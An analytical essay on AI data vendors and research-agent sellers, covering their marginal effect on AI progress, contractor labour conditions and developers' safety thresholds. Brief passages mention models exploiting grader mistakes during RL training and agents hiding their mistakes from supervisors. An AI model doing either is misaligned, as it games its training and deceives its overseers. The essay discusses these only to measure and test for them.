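Suppose a vendor's product accounts for 2% of a developer's yearly progress, meaning that progress would be 2% slower if the product vanished and nothing took its place. Suppose also that other vendors or the developer's own staff would have supplied 80% of its value anyway. The vendor then adds only the remaining 20%:

2% × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4% of a year's progress

That is about a day and a half per year. Both inputs are invented. The best models gain about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the vendor's contribution would be 0.06 points, which is too small for anyone to check against test scores.

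A product adds more when it is hard to replace. If other suppliers could replace only 20% of its value, perhaps because few people know the field, the same product would add 1.6%, or nearly six days. A developer behind the frontier with no data team of its own might depend on vendors much more.

| Product and buyer | Share of the buyer's progress | Share supplied anyway | Days added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
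| Ordinary tasks, leading developer | 2% | 80% | 1.5 |
| Scarce tasks, leading developer | 2% | 20% | 5.8 |
| Ordinary tasks, developer with no data team | 10% | 30% | 26 |

If a vendor's product saves five developers a day and a half each, the frontier still moves forward by a day and a half, because they all gain the time at once. But some products get built only because a vendor can sell them to many buyers. If an environment costs $1m to build and is worth $400,000 to each developer, no developer would build it alone, but a vendor could sell it to five of them for up to $2m in total. Since nobody would have supplied it otherwise, each buyer gains the full 2%, or about a week. Exclusive contracts remove this advantage by limiting the vendor to one buyer.

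The calculation also leaves out what people would otherwise be doing. A developer that replaced the vendor's work in-house would have to take staff off other projects. If this slowed its progress by 0.5%, the vendor would be adding 0.9%, or just over three days. But if the vendor's founders would have contributed 0.5% had they stayed at the developer, the vendor's net effect on the developer would be slightly negative.

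AI progress did not visibly slow when Scale lost customers to competitors in 2025, which gives some support to the replacement argument. But a delay of a few days would not have been visible, so this shows only that no single data vendor was essential.

Replacement works much less well if the whole trade stops than if one vendor closes. Suppose five vendors' products each account for 2% of a developer's progress. If one vendor closes, the other four can take over most of its orders, so the developer loses a day and a half of progress a year. If all five close at once, only the developer's own staff can replace the lost work. If they replace 40% of it, the developer loses 6% of its yearly progress, or 22 days. That is three times the sum of the five separate effects, so the vendors together make a considerable difference even though each can truthfully claim to make almost none.

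### Spread to followers and ordinary companies

Foody names big technology companies, developers of open models, application makers and the Fortune 500 as customers for methods that Mercor first built for frontier developers. He says they all draw on the same experts, evaluation methods and training infrastructure, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". A developer working alone would have kept general skills to itself, such as how to write a scoring rule that a model cannot cheat, but a vendor can carry them from one customer to another while keeping every customer's data confidential.

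Even so, followers would catch up slowly through vendors alone. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the follower in the table gains 26 days a year from vendors and the leader gains 1.5, the follower would need about five years to close a four-month gap.

Having competitors closer behind could push leaders to spend more and release sooner. It could also reduce what leaders earn from each advance, leaving them less money for the next one. It is unclear which effect is larger.

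Sales to ordinary companies affect frontier AI less directly. A bank that buys tasks to train a fraud model is not advancing general AI, but it helps pay for experts and software that the vendor can also use in its work for frontier developers.

### Dependence on rivals' models

Many sellers rely on models from companies they supply or compete with. A research agent needs a strong model to plan experiments and write code, and the strongest come from frontier developers. Mercor, for example, spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries, according to Foody.

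Those developers limit what customers may do with their models. AI Central's *Access Revoked* explains that Anthropic has twice enforced its ban on building competing AI systems. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, it cut off OpenAI after discovering that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch.

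Developers especially want to prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Elon Musk admitted under oath in 2026 that his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data. OpenAI regards this as a breach of its terms, while Musk called the practice standard in the industry. The admission came out only through a court case, which suggests developers have trouble detecting violations on their own.

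The coding tool Cursor shows how quickly a customer can become a competitor. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60bn and closed the purchase on 14 August. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor (Fortune, 2026).

Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new ones before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, given the conduct of Musk's other companies. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

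Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Anthropic promised the same day to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, so a replacement was on offer before the cutoff began. Developers using Cursor could also have connected it to their own OpenAI accounts.

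OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

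OpenAI has not explained its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses from the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI may want the revenue before its planned stock-market listing, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to it. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25bn a month for computing power. Companies that compete in one market depend on each other in another, so cutting a rival off completely is costly.

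A small seller of research agents has less to bargain with than SpaceX. It can protect itself by building its agents to work with several models, but an open-weight model is the safest fallback, because nobody can revoke a copy that the seller runs on its own chips. The seller would lose some quality, since at the recent pace of improvement a model four months behind would have roughly half the time horizon. In the simple version of METR's curve, cutting the time horizon from 16 hours to 8 lowers the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 67% to 50%. If each result takes 15 minutes to check, the customer saves about 47% of a person's time on those tasks instead of 64%.

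This assumes that the four-month gap also holds for research tasks. Developers' unreleased models are probably even further ahead. A seller could instead train its own model, as Mirendil has begun to do, but it would need far more money to match frontier models.

### Selling because automation is good or inevitable

Mechanize makes the boldest case for selling. In April 2025, its three founders announced that they were leaving Epoch AI to start a company that would help automate all work. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that they were widely criticised. The Arab Times quoted Anthony Aguirre, who praised their earlier research, as saying that automating most human labour would be "a huge loss for most humans".

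Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people have little control over which technologies appear. Inventors often make the same discovery independently once the groundwork exists. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Societies can do without a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but have failed to suppress those that offer a large and immediate advantage, such as nuclear weapons or strong encryption. In their view, full automation would offer such an advantage, because a machine that cleans a room by itself can be copied a thousand times, while a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person. The founders also expect automation to bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives, so they want it sooner.

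Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, argues in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, that people can still change the order in which technologies arrive. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. That example is not very strong, because no rival in the region had carts, so the Aztecs were under little pressure to adopt them. Renewable energy is a better example. Governments paid for it long before it could compete with coal, and it became competitive much earlier than it would have otherwise.

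One of Mechanize's own examples also leaves room for choice about timing. Barnett and his co-founders infer that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and they treat the two years that passed before OpenAI trained GPT-4 as a short delay. But at the recent rate, METR's time horizon doubles more than five times in two years, so a delay that long would give governments and workers much longer to prepare.

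Drago also asks why Mechanize recruits people if the outcome is fixed. The essay ends by inviting engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if engineers can affect the timing. If they can, the founders need to show that earlier is better. Arguing that someone else would do it does not help them, because that applies to the good they do as much as to the harm. A vendor that brings automation forward by a day and a half brings the cures, the job losses and the risks forward by the same amount.

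Jeff Clune, a co-founder of Recursive, makes a different argument based on inevitability. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that someone will build self-improving AI, so he wants careful people to do it. He has lost sleep over the dangers but believes that the benefits, such as curing diseases, outweigh them. He adds that the methods used to build self-improving AI can also make AI safer. His earlier research includes Rainbow Teaming, which automatically searches for prompts that make a model misbehave so that developers can fix the weaknesses.

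This is a better argument than Mechanize's, because a careful builder could change how safe the technology is as well as when it arrives. The argument holds only if Recursive is more careful than the company that would take its place, and stays that way when it has competitors. Clune promises to expand safety work as the technology becomes more powerful, but he sets no condition in his essay under which Recursive would stop.

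Recursive's own publicity also makes replacement look less likely. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, says in the Amazon press release that the company can work at a scale "very few teams in the world are capable of", and GV praises the founders as an exceptional group. If they are right, other companies would take longer to get the same results, and Recursive would have a larger effect on the timing. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that Clune gives self-improving AI a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five. So even if he is right that it will come eventually, a leading team may be able to bring it forward by several years.

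Discovery Loop bases its case on the benefits for science. Jacobs and Dean present it as a public benefit corporation, an American form of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its stated purpose is to automate machine learning, science and engineering. Dean believes the approach can help with parts of nearly all 14 "grand challenges" named by the US National Academy of Engineering.

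But because the company is starting with its own machine learning research, any effect on the pace of AI would come before most of the benefits to science. Dean says it is starting there because it gets rapid feedback on its own experiments. A company that cared only about scientific results could start with battery chemistry instead, although progress would probably be slower without better AI. The founders would probably have done similar research had they stayed at Google, so by leaving they may mainly have changed who can buy the results.

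### Selling only for safety or evaluation

A seller that fears faster AI could refuse to supply training tasks and offer only safety research and tests, to try to get protections in place before the dangers arrive. Drago defends this kind of steering in general, arguing for example that defences against cyberattacks need not come after the attacks. He proposes building tools that assist workers, but the same reasoning supports selling a test for deception before selling a more capable agent.

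The policy would be expensive to follow. Developers order far more training tasks than benchmarks, so a seller that accepted only benchmark orders would turn away more than 90% of requests, by one start-up employee's estimate. It might then find it hard to keep good engineers.

Tests can also speed up AI. A public test gives developers a target, and they can base training tasks on the tasks in it. OpenAI supported the development of one of Epoch AI's benchmarks and then used it to present its o3 model, according to the Arab Times. Foody describes Mercor's evaluations as a way to find out where more training would help, so Mercor can offer training after a test.

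A safety-minded seller could reduce this problem by keeping the test on its own computers and returning only a score. It would also have to limit the number of attempts, so that developers could not train towards the score. Safety research is harder to contain. Chen and colleagues used agents to search for ways to make models more honest, but someone could replace the benchmarks and use the same setup to search for ways to make models better at coding.

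Sellers of safety tests have reason to choose their products carefully, because some tests only replace ones that developers would have run anyway. If that is true of 80% of a seller's tests, only the other 20% make anyone safer. The best products would be tests that developers have little commercial reason to buy or build, such as tests of whether an agent hides its mistakes from the people supervising it. But then somebody else, such as a government or a charity, may have to pay for them.

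### Refusing to sell

People who think that faster AI is dangerous may decide not to take part. When Mechanize launched, Jeroen W commented on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He warned that people from the movement might again start a company that makes AI more capable instead of protecting humanity, as he thought they had with Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute, which organised an unsuccessful call for a pause in 2023, warns of "a runaway to superintelligence" in its *Statement* (2026). Even some people who build frontier models want a way to slow down. According to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI's chief scientist signed an open letter on the subject.

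The obvious objection to refusing to sell is that another vendor may fill most of the orders. A founder who refuses would then give up a business to delay AI by a day and a half per year. Clune adds that the replacement may care less about safety. He respects people who refuse, but wants those who worry about safety to join the work.

Drago replies that talented people are hard to replace. He cites Meta's reported offer of $1bn to a single researcher, who refused until the company added $500m. The offer shows how much Meta valued the researcher, but not how much AI would have slowed without that person. Still, when skills are this scarce, others would probably replace less of the lost work if a leading researcher refused than if a company that copies websites did. Refusal therefore achieves most when it comes from the people developers and investors most want to hire.

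Some people would refuse to sell even if their refusal changed nothing. They may think it is wrong to help cause a disaster, even if someone else would have helped in their place. By that reasoning, it would likewise be wrong to drive a getaway car even if the robbers could find another driver. The comparison holds only if selling the product is wrong to begin with, which Mechanize's founders deny.

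Vendors that care mainly about results can do more by acting together. In the five-vendor example, the developer is slowed by a day and a half a year if one vendor stops selling, and by 22 days if all five stop. If competition law allowed it, a vendor that wanted to stop but feared losing its business for nothing could promise to withdraw a product once most of its competitors had made the same promise. It would lose no orders unless enough of them did.

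## Whether AI will replace the people who label data and write tasks

A company that sells human expertise may lose its business to AI even if it decides to keep selling. Models already choose between answers, score work, write examples and build much of the software in which agents practise. In Sequoia Capital's recorded talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains which work his company still gives to people and why. Mercor earns its money from those people, so he has a financial reason to think they will remain necessary.

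### How AI labels, scores and builds

In the simplest method, a model compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, as crowd workers used to do. Studies from 2023 onwards found that these judges often favour longer answers, whichever answer comes first, and text from models like themselves. To counter the effect of order, a developer can ask twice with the answers swapped and keep only the verdicts that match. This doubles the cost and doesn't correct the preference for length, because the judge can favour the longer answer in both orders.

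A model can also score one answer at a time against a rubric. For a commentary on a revenue table, it might award two points for naming the region where sales fell most and one for giving the size of the fall. These judgements are narrower than deciding which commentary is better, so they leave less room for a general preference for long answers, but someone has to write the rubric.

Foody thinks a model cannot write reliable criteria for its own mistakes. He estimates that it might get half of them right and half wrong, which would make the scores too noisy for training. Suppose a rubric has five sound criteria and five faulty ones, each worth a point. A good answer that meets all the sound criteria and one faulty one scores 6. A poor answer that meets two sound criteria and all the faulty ones scores 7, so training would reinforce the poor answer.

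Models can write synthetic examples too, such as questions with worked solutions. Foody accepts that a weaker model can learn from tasks that a stronger one writes. A frontier model has no stronger model to learn from, so it needs an independent check on its work. In programming, running the code provides that check. In cybersecurity, one agent can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome gives the score.

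AI does a larger share of the work of building environments. For a legal environment that Mercor published, lawyers from large firms described a project they had worked on and outlined the messages, emails and files it would involve. Models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded them into a copy of Google Workspace. Experts write the questions and scoring criteria, often with an AI assistant that helps them see where a model's attempt went wrong. Agents and people then check the grader's scores on trial attempts.

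### How to tell whether a grader agrees with experts

Foody gave no figures for how often Mercor's automatic graders agree with its experts. Even a high percentage could mislead. If experts accept 90 of 100 answers, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

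For the grader that accepts everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Now suppose another grader rejects ten answers, including five of the ten that the experts rejected. It too agrees with the experts on 90 answers, but its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a grader should be compared with a second expert rather than with perfection. The disagreements between the two NeurIPS committees suggest that even a second expert may be a low standard in open-ended work.

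Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewer noticed many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers, which is slight recent evidence against Foody's claim that models can't find their own faults. However, it did not review any good papers.

### What a cheap label can cost

Suppose a developer needs labels for 1,000 items. People charge $5 an item, or $5,000 in total, while a model costs $0.02 an item, or $20. The developer has the model label everything, then pays people $500 to label the least certain 10% again. The total is $520, a saving of $4,480.

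One way to measure a model's certainty is to have it label each item several times and check whether the labels match. This works when the model is guessing. But a model that has learned a wrong rule, such as counting refunds as revenue, will give the same wrong label every time, and the item will never go to a person for review.

| Wrong labels among the 900 items the model keeps | Number of wrong labels | Saving for each wrong label |
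|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | $498 |
| 5% | 45 | $100 |
| 20% | 180 | $25 |

If people made no mistakes, AI labelling would be worthwhile only when a wrong label does less damage than the amount in the last column. But people do make mistakes, and if they also got 5% wrong, the all-human order would contain about 50 bad labels, slightly more than the 45 from the model. The model's errors could still do more harm if they were all alike, because another model trained on the labels would learn the mistake.

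Sending people the most doubtful 20% of items raises the cost to $1,020 but leaves the confident errors uncorrected. The developer would do better to spend the extra $500 on having people check a random 100 of the other 900 items. If 5% of the 900 are wrong, the check should find about five errors, and the chance of finding none is less than 1%. If all five involve refunds, the developer can find the other refund items and correct their labels. If the errors have nothing in common, it may have to pay people to label everything.

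Mistakes matter more in a grader used for reinforcement learning, because training favours answers that exploit them. A mistake that affects few answers at first can therefore affect most of them by the end of training.

### Whether demand for experts will last

Foody wrote in November 2026 that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. He argues that the United States alone has more than 800 occupations, and that each includes work nobody has yet tested a model on. Developers mostly don't train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, but in his talk he said he expects them to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, ten hours of an expert's time costs Mercor $1,500, and 100 hours would cost $15,000. If writing a task takes as long as doing it, Mercor could sell a tenth as many 100-hour tasks as ten-hour ones and still need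 the same number of expert hours.

The opposing view is that each task an expert sells hastens the end of demand for such tasks. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by circe, describes a mathematics student who wrote questions for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for contractors, and corrected a model's reasoning line by line. The essay's subtitle calls today's expert labellers "tomorrow's layoffs". The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Surge, writes problems that he expects no model to solve for two years, but ChatGPT then solves them in half an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

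Mercor's results show how quickly a model can learn from such work. The company trained an open-weight model on 1,800 tasks, using about $500,000 of computing power, and its score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. Easy tasks in that field are now worth less for training the model. But it still failed almost three-quarters of the test, so there was still much that lawyers could teach it.

Both sides can accept that individual tasks eventually stop being useful. They disagree about whether new work will replace those tasks fast enough, and for which workers. New demand for work by shipping lawyers, for example, doesn't help a copywriter whose field no longer interests developers.

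Mercor's growth supports Foody's view of total demand. The company's run rate almost quadrupled within a year, and its experts worked 2.5 million hours in one quarter. Foody also claims that developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. Data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*.

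But total hours would also grow if vendors hired from one profession until they had the data they needed, then hired from another. Longreads, introducing a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza, describes the trade as extracting expertise from whole professions before moving on to the next. Ruling this out would take figures for a single profession over several years, not just the total.

Foody's statement that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries is even weaker evidence about whether AI will replace the experts, because they are contractors and their pay is a separate cost. At Mercor's latest run rate, contractors would receive roughly $1.8bn to $2.1bn a year. Inference would cost as much only if salaries came to at least $600m, or $300,000 each for 2,000 employees. Mercor clearly uses a lot of AI, but the ratio doesn't show whether it needs less expert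 time for each task.

### Cuts in general labelling

The evidence that AI has replaced generalist workers is also weaker than the job losses might suggest. In April 2026 the outsourcing firm Sama made more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi redundant after Meta ended its contract. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that, according to one of them, management blamed a Swedish newspaper's exposé of intimate footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. If so, Meta dropped these workers because of bad publicity, not because a model could do their jobs.

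Scale closed Remotasks, its older platform for simple tasks, in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024. It cited security, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Some Venezuelan workers blame generative AI for a shortage of simple jobs, and developers have shifted spending from crowd workers to experts. Automation may well explain part of the decline in simple work, but lost contracts, moves to other countries and changes in what developers want would look much the same to the workers.

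### Pay by skill and country

Most published rates come from advertisements. In the table below, the figures for Mercor are from Dagens PS, those for Outlier are from Infobae, and the Brazilian average is from *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026).

| Work | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Doctors at Mercor | $110 to $250 |
| Lawyers at Mercor | $60 to $150 |
| American doctors at Outlier | up to $180 |
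| Average AI trainer, by Mercor's compilation of job-site data | $31 |
| Swahili work in Tanzania at Outlier | up to $12.50 |
| Tagalog work in the Philippines at Outlier | up to $7.50 |
| Small data tasks in Brazil, on average | under $2 |

Outlier offers an American doctor up to 24 times as much as it offers a Tagalog speaker in the Philippines. That ratio reflects differences in both skill and location, since the doctor checks cardiac reports and the Tagalog job may require only fluency. Measuring the effect of location alone would require comparing doctors' pay for the same task in both countries.

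A researcher writing for ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that highly qualified workers in rich countries can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that tasks that pay this much are rare. Most of the people the researcher interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, for as little as A$6 a day.

Contractors can earn much less than the advertised rate. The student in circe's essay saw a rate of $50 an hour, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. If both kinds of task took equal time, he would have averaged $37.50. He also earned nothing for a question that the model solved too quickly. If that happened to a third of his questions, his average would have fallen to about $29. As models improve, more questions will fail this test, so contractors may lose income even if the advertised rate stays the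 same.

Experts' earnings depend on their hours as well as their rates. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese account of Dzieza's reporting. If that figure fits the quarter in which Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours, they averaged about 6.4 hours a week, or about $710 a week at Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour. Foody also says more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. Spread over five million people, the quarter's work would average half an hour each.

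### Sudden endings and surveillance

Contractors often cannot tell how long their work will last. Katya, a writer who had lost work to ChatGPT, joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. Managers paused it after two days and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for a deposit on a flat. Infobae also relays Dzieza's account of a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

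Cook reports in *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* that Outlier's terms allow it to withhold "some or all amounts accrued" after a violation and to close accounts without notice. Vendors need some power like this to deal with cheating, but a worker who is wrongly accused can lose weeks of pay. According to Dagens PS, one contractor who denied cheating said they lost $3,000 this way.

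Vendors also monitor people while they work. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software on her computer. Outlier workers told the Guardian that a program called Hubstaff took screenshots of their browsers, according to Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026).

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A researcher who studied the platform for two years told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours, which is about one task every seven minutes without a break.

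Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people accurately, that workers know their rates before accepting a task, and that they must switch on the screen recording themselves (Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*). Workers' consent to the recording means less if they would lose the job by refusing.

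Some data workers don't want a conventional job. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, criticises low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for work, but acknowledges that workers value the flexibility.

### Contractors or employees

Most of these people work as independent contractors, so they generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the vendors control these workers so closely that they are employees.

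Under California's ABC test, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free of its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing that kind of work. A data vendor would struggle to prove the second condition, since producing data is its usual business. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, makes this point about Scale in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*.

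Steve McKinney sued Scale in December 2024, alleging that it had promised him $25 an hour and paid a fraction of that. Scale and the other defendants agreed to pay $12.5m but deny breaking the law. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. A judge gave it preliminary approval and held a final hearing on 30 October 2026, but had not ruled by 17 November, according to Infobae. Lawyers may take up to about $4.2m, which would leave $8.3m before other costs, or $830 each if 10,000 people shared it.

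The settlement does not establish that the workers were employees. King & Siegel see the payment as a sign that Scale would have struggled to pass the test. But companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial, and $12.5m is little more than 1% of Scale's projected revenue for 2026.

The case against Mercor covers more people. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports that White v. Mercor, filed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor asked the court to send the dispute to individual arbitration, where each worker would have to bring a claim alone before a private arbitrator, which few people would do over a few hundred dollars. The court ruled on Mercor's requests on 12 November but had not published the text by 16 November, so it was unclear whether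 the case could continue as a group claim.

Other vendors face similar claims. A contractor sued Surge in May 2025 over unpaid training and time limits that cut his pay (Los Angeles Times, *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers*, 2025). In July 2026, a company that recruits college students to train AI was sued in California (Morse, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, 2026). Scale's contractors also sued in January 2025 over psychological harm from violent and sexual material. Scale disputed the claims and said that some safety work involves sensitive content (Inc., *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*).

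The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the day another worker filed a wage claim (Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*). This is part of the reason workers have had to rely on private lawsuits.

If workers win, human labels will probably cost more. In the earlier example, if human labels rose from $5 to $6 each, the all-human order would cost $1,000 more but the mixed one only $100 more. Better conditions could therefore give developers another reason to replace contractors.

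### Figures that would settle the dispute

Vendors could test Foody's prediction with records they already keep. They would need to look at each field separately, because a boom in medical work could hide a collapse in copywriting.

| Figure for one field, month by month | If demand for expertise keeps growing | If experts replace themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | Rise as models improve | Fall as models improve |
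| Earnings per hour, including unpaid time | Hold steady or rise | Fall |
| Human hours per 1,000 accepted tasks | Hold steady or rise as tasks get longer | Fall |
| Share of contractors still getting work a year later | Stays high | Drops |

Coding would be the best field to examine first, because AI developers have bought training data for it for years and models have become much better at it. If the hours people spend labeling data and writing tasks for coding are still rising, lawyers and doctors who do this work in their own fields have less reason to fear being replaced.

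Vendors should also record why each project ended. Otherwise, work lost because a customer left, as at Sama, could be mistaken for work lost to automation. Earnings figures need to include time spent on training, waiting and rejected work. Payroll records may omit this time, so a worker organisation could ask a random sample of contractors to keep time diaries. An outside auditor could then check the totals and publish them by field without naming any customer.

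## Which rules apply to the sellers and their customers

The main laws on advanced AI do not cover vendors, so they can keep figures like these private. Legislators wrote those laws for companies that train very large models, and a company that sells research agents may never train one. A hypothetical example shows where each rule begins to apply. The seller has 40 employees and $20m in annual revenue, and its agents run on another company's model. The customer, a frontier developer with billions of dollars in revenue, uses the agents to improve its next model.

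### Developers' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework describing the capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and all three include automated AI research. The frameworks are voluntary and each covers only the company that wrote it, so the 40-person seller has no duties under any of them. But GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that such frameworks served as a foundation for legal rules in California, New York and the EU.

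Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two alternative tests. Anthropic meets the first if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. If those employees cost $500m a year, models that did the same work for $2.5bn a year would meet the test.

The second test is the doubling of pace discussed earlier. Anthropic meets it if it sees AI capabilities improve, or expects them to improve, at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

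Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate therefore brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate.

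A July 2026 revision also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose good ideas were running out and progress would have halved without AI, but AI kept it at its old pace. Progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold.

Crossing it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if capabilities far outpaced safety research. Anthropic now plans to log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for problems, and publish risk reports that at least one independent outsider has reviewed. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or if all its leading competitors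 can make that case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level covers fully automated AI research, or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

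These levels may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* links the company's new precautions to the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and to early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

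In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that cyber threshold, which meant stronger safeguards before release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also paused some training and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

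### Whether bought research counts

OpenAI's High level, Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's first test all concern what a particular model can do. Anthropic will at least have tested the underlying model if the seller's agents run on Claude. But if they run on another company's open-weight model, Anthropic could buy any amount of research from the seller without changing what its own models can do.

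Outsourcing could make Anthropic's first test easier to meet. If the company bought half its research from outside and laid off half its researchers, its models would need to replace only those who remained.

Anthropic's second test does not specify whose AI has to cause the acceleration. Suppose a developer's models used to gain ten points a year on a capability index and now gain 20. Of the extra ten points, agents from outside sellers account for four, the developer's own models for three and new chips for three. Seven of the extra points would be attributed to AI if bought research counts, but only three if it does not, and the developer could then more easily argue that automation was not a substantial cause. Counting bought research fits the purpose of the test better, because self-reinforcing progress is just as dangerous when the agents come from a supplier.

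Human-written tasks are harder to classify. They probably belong with the factors that Anthropic excludes, such as extra staff. But data vendors use AI to build environments and draft tasks, and a developer would have to ask the vendor how much of the work people did, since it cannot tell from an invoice.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy could reveal a seller's work. The executive responsible for the policy reviews major contracts, although the policy's only example is a deployment partnership. Anthropic also recommends that all frontier developers restrict what contractors, as well as employees, can do with the most capable models. But Anthropic may leave information out of its public risk reports to honour a contract with a third party, so a seller with a strict confidentiality clause might not appear in them. An outside reviewer would normally see the full version.

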